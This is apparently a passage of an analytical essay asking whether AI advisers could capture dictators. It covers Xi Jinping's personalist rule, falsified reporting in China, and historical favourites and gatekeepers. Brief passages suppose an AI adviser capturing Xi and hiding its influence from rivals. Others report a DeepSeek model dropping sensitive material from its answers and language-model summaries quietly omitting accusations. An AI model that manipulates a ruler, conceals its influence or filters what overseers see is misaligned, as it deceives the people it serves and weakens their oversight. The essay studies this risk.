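The main datasets cannot settle whether China under Xi is a personalist dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues label China party-based throughout, and their yearly personalism scores stop in 2010, two years before Xi took over. Blattman and colleagues nevertheless name Xi and Putin as rulers who have systematically removed institutional checks.

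Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who helped create the eight-indicator score, applied it to Xi in 2018 with Andrea Kendall-Taylor in Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman?*. They concluded that he had not yet crossed the threshold into personalist dictatorship but was moving closer. High office depended on loyalty to him, and he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no armed force loyal to him alone, and competence still counted in the party. He had also risen through that party rather than creating it, and leaders usually meet more resistance from a party they did not create.

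The purges since then would probably change some of the answers. If a coder now also answered "yes" on military promotions and purges of officers, for a total of five, and "no" on whether Xi has founded a party or a paramilitary force, the only indicator left would be whether the party's executive committee merely approves what he has decided. In the simplified model used earlier for the imaginary general, Xi scores 0.37 if that answer is "no" and 0.72 if it is "yes", so much of the difference between a strong party leader and a personalist dictator depends on what happens in meetings that no outsider attends.

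In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, Susan Shirk argues that personalistic rule has returned. Gueorguiev argues that Xi can gain power without the party losing it. He says Xi worked through the party's vague rules with the help of other leaders, and let others run some important bodies, including the anti-corruption commission. Parts of this argument no longer hold, including his example that Xi had respected the retirement rule.

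The party still follows many of its procedures. Its Central Committee met in October 2026, confirmed the expulsions, promoted ten alternate members to fill empty seats and scheduled the next congress for 2027. Yet only 162 of its 205 full members attended, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*, and the committee disciplined 34 of its full and alternate members. The procedures seem to work well for carrying out Xi's decisions, but there is little sign that anyone can use them to stop him. This would be the best combination for an AI adviser that had captured him, because a party of about 100 million members that can carry out orders but not refuse them gives its leader more reach than a broken party would.

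### Growth figures before and after 2012

Chinese local officials had reason to inflate their growth figures long before Xi, because their superiors used the figures to decide whom to promote. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace, who co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* essay with Farrell, compared provinces' reported economic growth with growth in their electricity use, which is harder to fake. Reported growth exceeded growth in electricity use by a wider margin in years when a province's leadership changed, when good figures were most useful to officials seeking promotion.

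The national statistics bureau knew that local figures were too high and corrected for it. Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, checked those corrections against value-added tax records. Firms have no reason to pay tax on sales they never made, so tax data give an estimate of output less open to political pressure. The bureau's corrections were about right until 2008. Local exaggeration then grew, but the bureau did not increase its corrections to match. Chen and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016. Over eight years, an error of that size makes the economy look roughly 14 per cent larger than it is.

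The corrections began to fail four years before Xi took power, when Hu Jintao led the party and its leaders still shared decisions, which counts against the theory that personal rule is to blame. A more likely cause is the huge stimulus programme after the 2008 financial crisis, which gave local governments ambitious investment targets. The study covers years only up to 2016, before the end of term limits and the purge of the military commission, so it cannot show whether reporting got worse as Xi's power peaked.

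Some changes under Xi should have made the figures more accurate. In a 2022 book on numbers in Chinese politics, Wallace argues that Xi moved away from judging officials by a few targets and relied more on direct supervision from Beijing. Several provinces admitted to past fraud, and since 2019 the national bureau has calculated provincial output itself. Officials who are no longer promoted for growth have less reason to invent it, though they may have reasons to falsify other information.

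### The first weeks of Covid-19

The best-known failure of reporting under Xi came at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan. Doctors there noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. Police reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang for warning colleagues. The city reported no new cases for much of early January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government had built an online system through which hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, but local health officials in Wuhan wanted to vet the cases first, which defeated its purpose. The government confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and closed off the city three days later.

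Officials took longer to tell the public about the outbreak than to tell Beijing. Xi later said that he had given instructions about it on 7 January. Citing internal documents, the Associated Press reported that the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. For at least six days, senior officials knew much more than they told the public. They decided to conceal the bad news and were not deceived themselves.

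The first SARS cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, under the collective leadership that preceded Xi, and officials hid the extent of the outbreak in Beijing until a retired army surgeon exposed it the following April. That leadership took about five months to admit what Xi's government admitted in about four weeks. The viruses and the technology differed, so this does not prove that reporting had improved under Xi, but it makes the Wuhan outbreak weak evidence that reporting had deteriorated.

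A smaller episode in 2022 shows that local officials can falsify digital data as well as written reports. During the pandemic, a colour code on people's phones determined whether they could travel. When several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' money, officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Anyone in Beijing looking at the health data would have seen a cluster of infection risks instead of a bank scandal. The manipulation became known because the depositors complained publicly.

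### Statistics that disappeared

In August 2023 the statistics bureau stopped publishing the unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, which had reached a record 21.3 per cent in June. It resumed in January 2024 with a new series that excluded students and started at 14.9 per cent. The bureau argued that students looking for part-time work should not count as unemployed. That view is defensible, though the timing of the change was convenient for the government.

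Officials can still collect a number and send it upward after they stop publishing it, so Xi may have known the real rate all along. Withdrawing the number harms his information indirectly, because journalists, investors and academics can no longer spot mistakes in it, and an official who exaggerates is less likely to be questioned. Officials who compile a figure may also adjust it without being asked if they conclude that their superiors don't want to hear it.

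### What punishment does to reports

Gueorguiev predicted in 2018 that censorship and the end of collective decision-making would discourage critics and so make it harder for the regime to see problems coming. Xi's anti-corruption campaign could make this problem worse or better. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026) explains that before 2012, local party leaders controlled the budgets, staff and promotions of the agencies that were supposed to investigate them. Such agencies will rarely report those leaders. Inspectors sent from Beijing depend less on them and may find out more.

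There is little evidence that Xi's discipline campaigns changed behaviour as much as the party claims. An earlier study had found that firms linked to "princelings", the relatives of senior leaders, bought less land after his anti-corruption campaign began. *Are Princelings Truly Busted?* (2025) repeated the analysis after removing duplicate transactions, and the change after 2012 was no longer statistically significant. Both studies cover land deals rather than upward reporting, but land deals are one of the few areas where researchers have checked whether central discipline changed local behaviour.

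*China's Record Party Purge*, an opinion article in Khaama Press, cites official data showing that the authorities punished 983,000 people in 2025, or about one for every hundred party members. It also counts 141,000 cases of "formalism and bureaucratism", which means red tape and empty box-ticking. Most of these offences now involve inaction or dodging responsibility. Officials can therefore get into trouble for making mistakes or for avoiding them by not acting. Their safest response may be to produce a lot of paperwork describing energetic work, which is the formalism the party complains about. The case numbers don't measure how common this is, because they also rise when inspectors look harder.

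There is little direct evidence on whether officials lie to their superiors more than they did before 2012. But fear has probably made officials more reluctant to object to a policy Xi has chosen. That can damage his judgement even if every figure he reads is accurate.

### Language models in government offices

Officials have begun to use AI for much of this paperwork. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees" built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks such as drafting documents and sorting residents' requests. Claims about their speed and accuracy come from the district itself. *The New York Times* described officials using DeepSeek in settings from courtrooms to crisis lines. National guidance in October 2025 encouraged government offices to use language models for routine work and to help with decisions, but not to replace the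 people who make them.

Chinese rules require companies that offer chatbots to the public to keep political content within the party's limits, and officials can review sensitive functions. The 2023 rules do not cover tools that an office uses only internally. But if an office installs a model built for the public market, the model may keep its trained behavior even without the filters on the company's website.

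*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or put in milder words. The model tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and public mobilisation, the subjects on which a ruler most needs to hear what his officials would prefer to leave out.

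*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four Western models rated the moral acceptability of actions on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers presented scenarios about institutions and corruption, along with control scenarios, in both Mandarin and English. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on the institutional scenarios in Mandarin, as one would expect if moderation targets Chinese-language discussion of government. The test was exploratory, though, and it concerned moral ratings, not the summaries and briefings that officials write.

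The two findings could matter for upward reporting. Suppose a county receives 400 letters about a land dispute, and 100 of them accuse a named official. A clerk asks a model for a one-page summary, which mentions "concerns about procedure" and omits the accusations. The county sends the page to the province, which uses a similar model to condense 50 such pages. Nobody has lied, and an honest clerk who trusted the model would never notice the omission. Whether this happens often is unknown.

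There is no reliable information about whether Xi uses a language model himself, or how much of his reading material officials have drafted with one. He has led Politburo discussions of AI policy, but this does not show that he relies on the technology.

### How exposed is Xi compared with his predecessors?

Xi almost certainly has more reach than Hu Jintao had. An adviser who won over Hu would still have had to get past a Standing Committee with its own factions. The stakes in China have also grown since 2012, because the country has far more computing power and a stronger army, but that would be true under any leader. If Xi has twice Hu's reach, he would have to be half as easy to steer for the product of reach and ease of steering to stay the same.

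Xi might be able to judge independently of his advisers. He has expelled generals he promoted himself, which suggests that he does not trust easily. He also seems able to change course, since his government dropped most of its zero-Covid restrictions on 7 December 2022. But protests had broken out in many cities the month before, and the economy was under obvious strain. A reversal prompted by an unwelcome report, before the problem was visible to the public, would be better evidence of independence.

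Researchers could learn more by extending the tax-record comparison beyond 2016 and separating provinces led by Xi's former subordinates from the rest. If those provinces inflate their growth figures more, the people Xi trusts most are misinforming him, and he is more exposed than a leader who balanced several factions. If their figures are more accurate, his personal network may be giving him information that Hu could not get. It would also help to know whether the ministries and the party's offices condense their reports with the same model. Hu's rival factions had reasons to contradict one another, and Xi could lose even the rivalry between ministries if they all came to rely on the same software.

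## Favourites and mystics who dominated rulers

The first premise of Harari's argument is that an adviser can capture a ruler. Much of the evidence for it comes from the history of favourites, advisers whose power rests on the ruler's personal trust or affection. Four of the best known are Sejanus in Rome, Struensee in Denmark, Rasputin in Russia and José López Rega in Argentina. Useful points of comparison are how each man gained trust, what need he met, which decisions he demonstrably changed, who resisted him and how his influence ended.

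The question about decisions is the hardest to answer. The ruler's conduct after the favourite was gone sometimes suggests whose wishes he had been following.

### Sejanus and Tiberius

Tiberius was an experienced general of 54 when he became emperor in AD 14. Sejanus soon took sole command of the Praetorian Guard, the imperial bodyguard, and helped so much with governing that Tiberius called him the partner of his labours. In AD 26 the roof of a cave fell in while the emperor was dining there, and Tiberius trusted Sejanus even more after Sejanus shielded him with his body.

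Ancient writers blame Sejanus mainly for the emperor Tiberius's treatment of the family of Germanicus, his dead nephew, whose sons were in line for the throne. Sejanus encouraged Tiberius to fear them. Tiberius banished Germanicus's widow Agrippina and her eldest son in AD 29 and imprisoned her second son the next year. But Tiberius did not always do what Sejanus wanted, and in AD 25 he refused Sejanus's request to marry the widow of Tiberius's own son.

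By then Sejanus had many enemies in Agrippina's circle. According to the historian Josephus, Antonia, the emperor's sister-in-law, brought about his ruin by sending a letter of warning to Tiberius on Capri. Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a long letter. On 18 October AD 31 Sejanus listened to it, expecting a new honour, but it eventually denounced him, and he was dead by nightfall.

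Tiberius did not release Agrippina or her son after Sejanus's death, and both died in custody in AD 33. The historian Tacitus blamed Sejanus for the emperor's withdrawal from Rome but had doubts, because Tiberius stayed away for six years after Sejanus died. Suetonius claimed that Tiberius had used Sejanus to destroy Germanicus's family. Tiberius may have gone on believing Sejanus's lies, but the evidence fits the explanation that the two men had similar aims at least as well as the explanation that Sejanus controlled him.

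### Struensee and Christian VII

Christian VII became king of Denmark-Norway in 1766, aged 16. He soon had fits of rage and came to believe he was a changeling. The law made him an absolute monarch and made no provision for a king unfit to rule. In 1768 the court hired Johann Friedrich Struensee, a 30-year-old German doctor, to look after him on a foreign tour. Christian liked him and brought him back to Copenhagen as his personal physician. Struensee also became the lover of the neglected queen, Caroline Matilda.

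Struensee owed his rise to political allies as well as to charm. Langen and Stjernfelt (2022), in *The World's First Full Press Freedom*, describe a group of reforming officers who wanted to break the power of the nobles on the State Council and have the king govern by direct order. Struensee knew one of them from his years in Altona, then a Danish town next to Hamburg, and the group saw that his closeness to the king could help them.

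The first great reform came in September 1770, when Christian, with Struensee in the room, wrote six instructions in his own hand, one of which abolished censorship. Struensee had his own reasons for wanting this, because the Danish authorities had banned a journal he edited and had once banished his grandfather for his religious writings. But the king admired the French Enlightenment, and in Paris in 1768 he had arranged to meet Diderot and other philosophers against his advisers' wishes. So it would be hard to show that Struensee changed the king's mind about censorship.

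Struensee's later control is much easier to document. By the end of 1770 the State Council was gone and every petition to the king went through him. An order of 14 July 1771 then made him Cabinet Minister. Until then, cabinet orders, which were commands issued directly from the king's office, had needed Christian's signature to have legal force. The July order let Struensee write down what the king had told him and issue it under his own signature, and officials had to obey as if the king had signed. Struensee was supposed to give Christian a weekly summary of these orders, but this check depended on the king, who was ill, reading the summary and remembering what he had said.

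Langen and Stjernfelt put Struensee's output at almost 2,000 pieces of legislation, or about four a day over sixteen months. A narrower count gives 1,069 cabinet orders between 18 December 1770 and 16 January 1772, or about 19 a week. The orders covered torture, forced peasant labour, the law courts, marriage and much else. Historians still disagree about how much Christian contributed. Langen and Stjernfelt think he may have taken an active part early on but can hardly have done so by the end, given reports of his behaviour in the summer of 1771.

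Kongernes Samling's *Johann Friedrich Struensee*, a page by the Danish royal museum, credits him with "practically unlimited powers" from 1771. He had these powers on paper, but they were more limited in practice. About 200 unpaid sailors marched on the court in September and went home with a promise of their wages. When he tried to dissolve the infantry guard in December, armed guardsmen occupied part of the royal palace until he improved their terms. The king later declared that Struensee had issued the order to dissolve the guard without his knowledge, though by then Struensee's enemies controlled the king.

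Those enemies included the king's stepmother, several officers and Count Rantzau, the old friend who had recommended Struensee to the court. On the night of 17 January 1772 they went to Christian's bedroom and made him sign arrest orders. Struensee was beheaded in April. The new group soon reversed many of his reforms, but this is weak evidence of what Christian wanted, because he now signed what they gave him.

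Struensee's is the clearest case of an adviser controlling a state in a ruler's name. It is less certain that this was still capture at the end, because a captured ruler believes that he decides, and by late 1771 Christian may no longer have had any settled view of what his government was doing.

### Rasputin, Nicholas and Alexandra

Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with a reputation as a holy man, met Nicholas II and his wife Alexandra in 1905. Their only son, Alexei, had haemophilia, which they kept secret from the public. Alexandra came to believe that Rasputin's prayers kept Alexei alive. In 1912, when Alexei seemed to be dying, Rasputin telegraphed that the boy would recover, and he did. This may have been luck, but no doctor could give her the same assurance. Nicholas also liked to think that Rasputin spoke for ordinary Russian peasants.

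Rumours spread that Rasputin was the empress's lover, a German spy and the secret ruler of Russia. No good evidence supports the affair or the spying. The evidence that he influenced appointments is better, because Alexandra wrote constantly to Nicholas after he left for army headquarters in 1915, passing on the opinions of "our Friend", as she called Rasputin.

With Rasputin's support, Alexandra pressed Nicholas to appoint Alexei Khvostov as interior minister in 1915. In September 1916 she wrote that Rasputin begged Nicholas to give Alexander Protopopov the same post. Nicholas replied that Rasputin's opinions of people could be strange and that he needed to think about it, but he made the appointment within weeks. In November he decided to dismiss Protopopov and asked Alexandra to leave Rasputin out of the matter. She came to headquarters to argue with him, and Protopopov kept his post.

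Nicholas ignored Rasputin on other matters. He made the most important decision of his reign, to go to war in 1914, despite Rasputin's warning against it. In 1916 he appointed a justice minister, Makarov, and a prime minister, Trepov, whom Alexandra regarded as Rasputin's enemies.

Recent historians disagree about how much political power Rasputin had. Alexander Bokhanov considers it largely a myth that served opponents of the monarchy. Joseph Fuhrmann, who edited Nicholas and Alexandra's wartime letters, argues that Rasputin played a substantial part in choosing ministers. Douglas Smith, in his 2016 biography, rejects many of the legends but accepts that Rasputin had real influence during the war. He also stresses how much the public's belief in that influence harmed the monarchy.

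The letters don't separate Rasputin's wishes from Alexandra's, so they cannot fully settle the argument. She had strong political views, and quoting a holy man was a good way to press them on her husband. Ambitious men courted Rasputin to reach her. Two noblemen, one of them the tsar's cousin, killed him in December 1916 with the help of a right-wing politician. Nicholas still kept Protopopov and soon parted with Trepov, who had tried to get Protopopov removed. Rasputin's death should have made more difference if he alone had been keeping Protopopov in office, so Alexandra was probably the steadier influence.

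### López Rega and the Peróns

José López Rega, whom Argentines nicknamed "the Warlock", was a former policeman who wrote books on astrology and the occult. He met Isabel Perón in 1965, when she was visiting Argentina on behalf of her exiled husband, Juan, and then joined their household in Madrid. He served the ageing Juan as a secretary and general helper, and shared Isabel's interest in spiritualism.

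When the Peronists returned to power in May 1973, López Rega became minister of social welfare. In July the president and vice-president resigned to make way for Perón, and López Rega's son-in-law, Raúl Lastiri, served as interim president until Perón won a new election. López Rega also organised the Triple A, a death squad that murdered left-wing opponents. Some estimates put its victims at 1,500. Historians dispute how much Perón knew about it. Perón had his own quarrel with the Peronist left, so the killings are not proof that López Rega controlled him.

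Perón died on 1 July 1974, and Isabel, his vice-president, succeeded him with little political experience. López Rega now had far more influence. In June 1975 his ally Celestino Rodrigo became economy minister, sharply devalued the peso and raised fuel prices. Isabel refused to approve the large pay rises the unions had negotiated, but gave in after they called a general strike. Under pressure from the unions and the army, López Rega resigned on 11 July and left for Spain with the title of ambassador. Rodrigo was out of office within days. The armed forces overthrew Isabel the following March.

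### Did the ruler have to be weak?

| Favourite | How he gained trust | Need he met | Evidence that he changed decisions | Main opponents | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sejanus | Long service, and a rescue | Security and help with governing | Weak | Agrippina's circle, Antonia | Execution on the emperor's orders, AD 31 |
| Struensee | Medical care | Calm, and relief from state business | Strong, at least from mid-1771 | Nobles, guardsmen, the king's stepmother | Palace coup and execution, 1772 |
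| Rasputin | Prayers for a sick child | Hope for the heir's life | Moderate for some ministers, weak for war and peace | Ministers, politicians, the tsar's relatives | Murder, 1916 |
| López Rega | Service to the Peróns in exile | Help for Juan, guidance for Isabel | Weak under Juan, moderate under Isabel | Unions, army | Resignation and departure, 1975 |

All four rulers were ill, old, bereaved or afraid for a child at some point, but this is not very informative, because most long-serving rulers could be described the same way. If 80 per cent of rulers fit the description, four picked at random would all fit it 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

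The evidence that a favourite controlled the ruler is strongest for Christian, who was seriously ill, and fairly good for Isabel Perón, who was newly widowed and inexperienced. It is weakest for Tiberius and Juan Perón, who had both spent decades in war or politics. This supports the view that survivors are hard to fool, although two experienced rulers are too few to establish it. None of the convincing cases involves the kind of man who wins a personalist dictatorship by defeating his rivals.

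Favourites also gained influence over rulers whose power was checked. Isabel Perón headed a constitutional government, and Choi Soon-sil, a private confidante with no office, later influenced an elected president of South Korea. Weak checks seem to let a favourite's control extend further. Struensee could remake the law of two kingdoms by decree, whereas the unions prevented López Rega's ally from holding down wages.

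A favourite can also create the personal rule that he exploits. With the State Council gone, ministries had to go through Struensee's office even to communicate with one another. A researcher who scored Denmark from its institutions would conclude that the king was gaining power, when it was his doctor, Struensee. The eight indicators of personalism could mislead in the same way today, since a coder might credit the leader with appointments or a paramilitary force that were his adviser's work.

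Other members of the elite brought down Struensee, Rasputin and López Rega fairly quickly. Struensee lasted sixteen months after the September 1770 reforms, Rasputin about as long after Nicholas left for headquarters, and López Rega a year after Perón's death. Sejanus dominated Rome for about eight years before the emperor himself struck him down. These men took titles and jobs, or gave them to friends, so their rivals knew whom to blame. An AI adviser would not need to do either, so rivals might find its influence harder to notice.

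### How often does it happen?

People remember these cases because they were spectacular. Advisers who tried and failed to win over a king were usually forgotten. Suppose 1,000 ambitious advisers try to capture their rulers and 50 succeed. Historians write about 40 of the 50 who succeed but only 19 of the 950 who fail. A reader of those 59 cases would conclude that 68 per cent of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

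Some of the missing cases are predecessors of the famous favourites. Sejanus's father, Seius Strabo, commanded the same guard under the same emperor and went on to govern Egypt, but is remembered mainly for his son. Before Rasputin, Nicholas and Alexandra had welcomed a French healer, Monsieur Philippe, and Mitya Kozelsky, a disabled holy man who struggled to speak, but neither is known to have chosen an interior minister.

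Advisers who fall dramatically are also more likely to become famous. After the 1772 coup, Ove Guldberg, the secretary to the king's half-brother, slowly gathered power at Christian's court. Langen and Stjernfelt write that his powers as Cabinet Secretary from 1774 were dictatorial and similar to Struensee's. He kept them until 1784, when the crown prince got Christian to sign another set of papers. Guldberg lasted far longer than Struensee, yet novelists and film-makers have much preferred Struensee, the doctor who slept with the queen. If quiet captures like Guldberg's are common, the famous cases make capture look more dramatic and shorter-lived than it usually is.

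The four cases show that an adviser can gain great control over a ruler, but not how often this happens. A proper sample would start with rulers chosen without regard to whether anyone captured them. Researchers would use payrolls, appointment diaries and court registers to list everyone with regular access to each ruler, so that forgotten doctors and confessors counted as much as Rasputin. They would then look for decisions on which the ruler and an adviser had initially disagreed, and record who prevailed. The people judging those disagreements should not know how the ruler's or the adviser's career ended.

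The sample would also have to be large. If 5 per cent of ruler-adviser pairs ended in capture, researchers would need about 460 pairs to estimate that share to within two percentage points. To find out whether personalist dictators are more easily captured than constrained rulers, they would need about 430 pairs of each kind, even if the true rates were as far apart as 10 and 5 per cent. Few archives are good enough for that. Researchers could start more modestly by listing everyone whom Alexandra recommended in Rasputin's name, noting what Nicholas had thought of each beforehand, and counting how often he gave way.

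## Gatekeepers who controlled access to dictators

A gatekeeper is an official who decides which people and papers reach the ruler. Unlike a favourite, who needs the ruler's trust or affection, he can gain great influence even if the ruler merely finds him useful. He also chooses when and in what order the ruler sees things, and he often turns the ruler's spoken wishes into written orders. Suppose a minister sends a dictator a written warning that a dam is unsafe. The dictator's secretary could lose the warning, hold it back until the dam is finished, or put it underneath a police report that the minister's brother has been meeting foreign diplomats. In the last case, both papers may be accurate, but the dictator is more likely to dismiss the minister than to inspect the dam.

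The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in a 1954 dialogue, published in Russian as *Разговор о власти и о доступе к властителю* (Schmitt 2007), that even an absolute monarch depends on reports, so anyone who reports to him already has a share of his power. In his view, the more power one person holds, the harder others fight over access to him, which Schmitt called the "corridor". When Otto von Bismarck resigned as German chancellor in 1890, for example, his main complaint was that the Kaiser wanted to hear ministers' reports without him present.

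Schmitt also thought that rulers who sought information elsewhere only became dependent on someone new. He cited Frederick the Great, who in old age supposedly spoke openly only to his valet Fredersdorf. The example is poor because Fredersdorf died when Frederick was in his mid-forties.

Schmitt had a personal reason to describe power this way. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, and the Americans interrogated him at Nuremberg after the war. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, reads the dialogue as partly a defence, since it let Schmitt present himself as never having had access to the ruler. Similar motives affect much of the evidence about Martin Bormann, the best-known gatekeeper of the twentieth century.

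### Bormann's rise

In July 1933 Bormann became chief of staff to Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi Party. Within a year he was travelling with Hitler and briefing him on events and requests. He also managed Hitler's private money and the rebuilding of his house in the Alps, the Berghof, where Bormann began to control who saw Hitler.

Hess flew to Britain on 10 May 1941 to seek peace. Two days later Hitler abolished the post of deputy and gave Hess's work to Bormann, as head of the Party Chancellery. Bormann now controlled party appointments, had the final say on civil service appointments, and helped review new laws. In April 1943 he also became Secretary to the Führer, which let him act officially in matters outside the party. The German archive portal Archivportal-D attributes his success to building his position as Hitler's subordinate and never appearing to be his equal.

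Hitler usually gave orders by word of mouth, so someone had to decide which of his remarks were orders. In July 1942 Bormann toured farms near Vinnytsia in Ukraine and told Hitler how healthy the local people looked. Hitler talked about the danger of a growing Slav population. Bormann then sent written instructions to Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, to encourage abortion, withhold vaccination and limit schooling. Rosenberg favoured a milder policy, but he could not easily dispute Bormann's instructions because he had not heard the conversation.

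Bormann also had people take notes on what Hitler said at dinner. One note-taker, Henry Picker, wrote that Bormann made him insert invented statements. The historian Mikael Nilsson argues that Bormann wanted notes he could use in disputes with other Nazi leaders.

Some of those leaders lost access to Hitler altogether. Rosenberg did not meet him after November 1943. Hans Lammers ran the Reich Chancellery, the state's counterpart to Bormann's office. He did not meet Hitler after September 1944 and complained to Bormann about it by letter. Bormann gained from both exclusions, but Hitler himself may not have wanted to see either man.

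A gatekeeper can also do harm by influencing how a ruler interprets the messages that reach him. On 23 April 1945, with Soviet troops in Berlin, Hermann Göring telegraphed from Bavaria to ask whether he should now take over as Hitler's successor. According to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was in the bunker, Hitler stayed calm until Bormann persuaded him that the telegram was an attempted coup. Bormann could make his case in person, while Göring was hundreds of kilometres away. Hitler stripped Göring of his offices, and Bormann had the SS arrest him.

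### Has Bormann's power been overstated?

An entry in German History in Documents and Images goes too far when it describes Martin Bormann as completely controlling access to Hitler and as practically the second man in the government. During the war, Hitler spent much of each day with his generals, whom Bormann did not control, and Goebbels, Himmler and Speer could usually reach Hitler. Bormann's brother Albert, with whom he was not on speaking terms, was one of Hitler's adjutants. In a letter of June 1942 in the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, Albert wrote to Lammers from Hitler's headquarters about a Reich Chancellery file, so some state business went through an office that Martin Bormann did not run.

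Lammers had some influence over what happened to Hitler's decisions after Bormann relayed them. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 11*, a witness who is almost certainly Lammers says he received those decisions from Bormann and passed them on "without deviating too strongly from their contents". In a sworn statement of November 1945, also in the project's collection, Lammers said that throughout the war he had sent draft laws to all the ministers and given them time to object.

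The fate of the Committee of Three also suggests that controlling access was not enough to run Germany. In January 1943 Hitler told Bormann, Lammers and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel to centralise control of the war economy. The three managed much of the business that reached Hitler from the party, the state and the army, but Goebbels, Göring and Speer, whom Hitler had left out, worked together against them. The committee met eleven times and had become irrelevant by the autumn.

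Bormann's campaign against the churches is a better test of his influence over Hitler himself, because Bormann wanted to press on while Hitler preferred to wait until after the war. In the summer of 1941 Bishop Galen of Münster preached against the seizure of monasteries and the killing of disabled people. Bormann wanted him hanged, but Hitler refused because he didn't want to create a martyr. Hitler also ordered a halt to the seizures, and Bormann had to send that order to the regional party leaders.

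These episodes fit the view of Hitler in a recent biography by the historian Peter Longerich. According to Richard Overy's review, Longerich rejects the idea of a "weak dictator" who could not control the rival elites around him, and holds that Hitler's wishes drove events. If Longerich is right, Bormann mostly carried out wishes Hitler already had, sometimes more harshly than Hitler had asked.

Much of the evidence for Bormann's dominance comes from rivals who survived the war. Speer, Göring and Lammers all stood trial at Nuremberg, where they could safely blame a man who had disappeared. Bormann had died in Berlin on 2 May 1945, but nobody could prove it at the time. The tribunal tried him in his absence, and his lawyer could not challenge the prosecution's account of how much Bormann had decided.

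### Stalin's secretary

Alexander Poskrebyshev held a similar position under Stalin for far longer. He began working with Stalin in 1924 and in 1930 became head of the Communist Party's Secret Section, which served as Stalin's private office. More than a hundred people eventually worked there. Poskrebyshev handled all of Stalin's documents and reportedly worked 16 to 18 hours a day. The émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky believed that he had a rubber stamp of Stalin's signature.

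Poskrebyshev's position did not protect his family. In 1939 the secret police arrested his wife Bronislava, a doctor with family ties to Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled enemy. Poskrebyshev pleaded with Stalin for her release, and Stalin offered to find him another wife. She was executed in October 1941, while her husband still managed Stalin's papers. Around the end of 1952 Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police, accused Poskrebyshev of losing secret documents, and Stalin removed him. The documents later turned up, but Stalin died in March 1953 without reinstating him.

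Poskrebyshev did have some influence. In April 1946 he drew Stalin's attention to the problems of two scientists working on a cancer drug, and they had a new laboratory before the end of the month. Other officials feared him. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that Poskrebyshev snarled at Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, two of the most senior men in the party, but only after Stalin had turned against them. There is no well-documented case of Poskrebyshev changing Stalin's mind on a question Stalin cared about.

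The two men differed partly because Bormann had his own organisation. A Nuremberg text on the history website PHDN describes how the party's regional leaders came to administer the civilian war effort, and how in August 1942 Bormann put every party agency at the disposal of Himmler's resettlement programme. Poskrebyshev's staff prepared documents and guarded secrets, and he could not have ordered anything on that scale.

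The rulers' habits probably mattered more than Bormann's organisation, which Hitler had given him and could have taken away. Stalin read an enormous amount, wrote instructions on documents, and saw his ministers and police chiefs in his office and at late-night dinners. If his secretary, Poskrebyshev, had hidden something important from him, one of them might have mentioned it the same evening. Hitler disliked files and lost interest in domestic affairs during the war, so Bormann had much more freedom in that area. Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Poskrebyshev may also have had no aims he was willing to risk his life for.

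### When the ruler was ill

For most of their time in power, Hitler and Stalin could read what they liked and summon whom they liked. Mao Zedong could do neither by the end of his life, because he was nearly blind for part of 1975 and could barely speak. He no longer attended party meetings regularly, and his nephew Mao Yuanxin, a 34-year-old provincial party official, carried messages between him and the Politburo. Mao also depended on Zhang Yufeng, a former train attendant who had become his secretary and could read his lips. Even Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, needed Zhang's permission to see him, and Zhang once turned away the premier, Zhou Enlai.

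Mao Yuanxin was an ally of Jiang and the other radicals later known as the Gang of Four. In late 1975 he complained to his uncle that Deng Xiaoping, who was then running the government, was turning against the Cultural Revolution. Some historians believe he also told Mao that Deng had planned the protests in Tiananmen Square in April 1976. Mao removed Deng that month. But Mao had already purged Deng once, in the 1960s, and had worried for years that others would undo the Cultural Revolution, so he may have needed little persuading. Mao chose Hua Guofeng as his successor over Jiang's group, presumably against his nephew's wishes. Hua had Mao Yuanxin and the Gang of Four arrested within a month of Mao's death.

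In Algeria, President Abdelaziz Bouteflika had a serious stroke in April 2013. He stopped giving speeches and rarely appeared in public, yet he won another election the following year. His younger brother Saïd, a university teacher with the title of special adviser, was widely believed to control access to him and to make decisions in his name. In November 2015 nineteen public figures, including old allies of the president, asked to meet him because they doubted that he knew what his government was doing, but they never got a meeting.

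Saïd's influence depended on the army's support. Mass protests began in February 2019, after the president announced that he would run for a fifth term, and on 26 March the army's chief of staff, General Ahmed Gaid Salah, called for the president's removal on grounds of ill health. Khaled Nezzar, a former defence minister, later said that Saïd had talked about declaring a state of emergency or dismissing the general. Even if Saïd could have produced such an order, he could not have made soldiers obey it. The president resigned on 2 April, and Saïd was arrested a month later.

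Both relatives held much less important posts than Bormann or Poskrebyshev, so a ruler's illness can apparently make up for a gatekeeper's lack of a senior post. A sick ruler reads less and has less contact with other people, which makes him more susceptible to capture. However, the public and the army usually know that he is ill and may begin to doubt that his orders are really his, which can reduce his reach. If he is too ill to follow events at all, the gatekeeper is replacing him rather than capturing him.

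### What limited the gatekeepers

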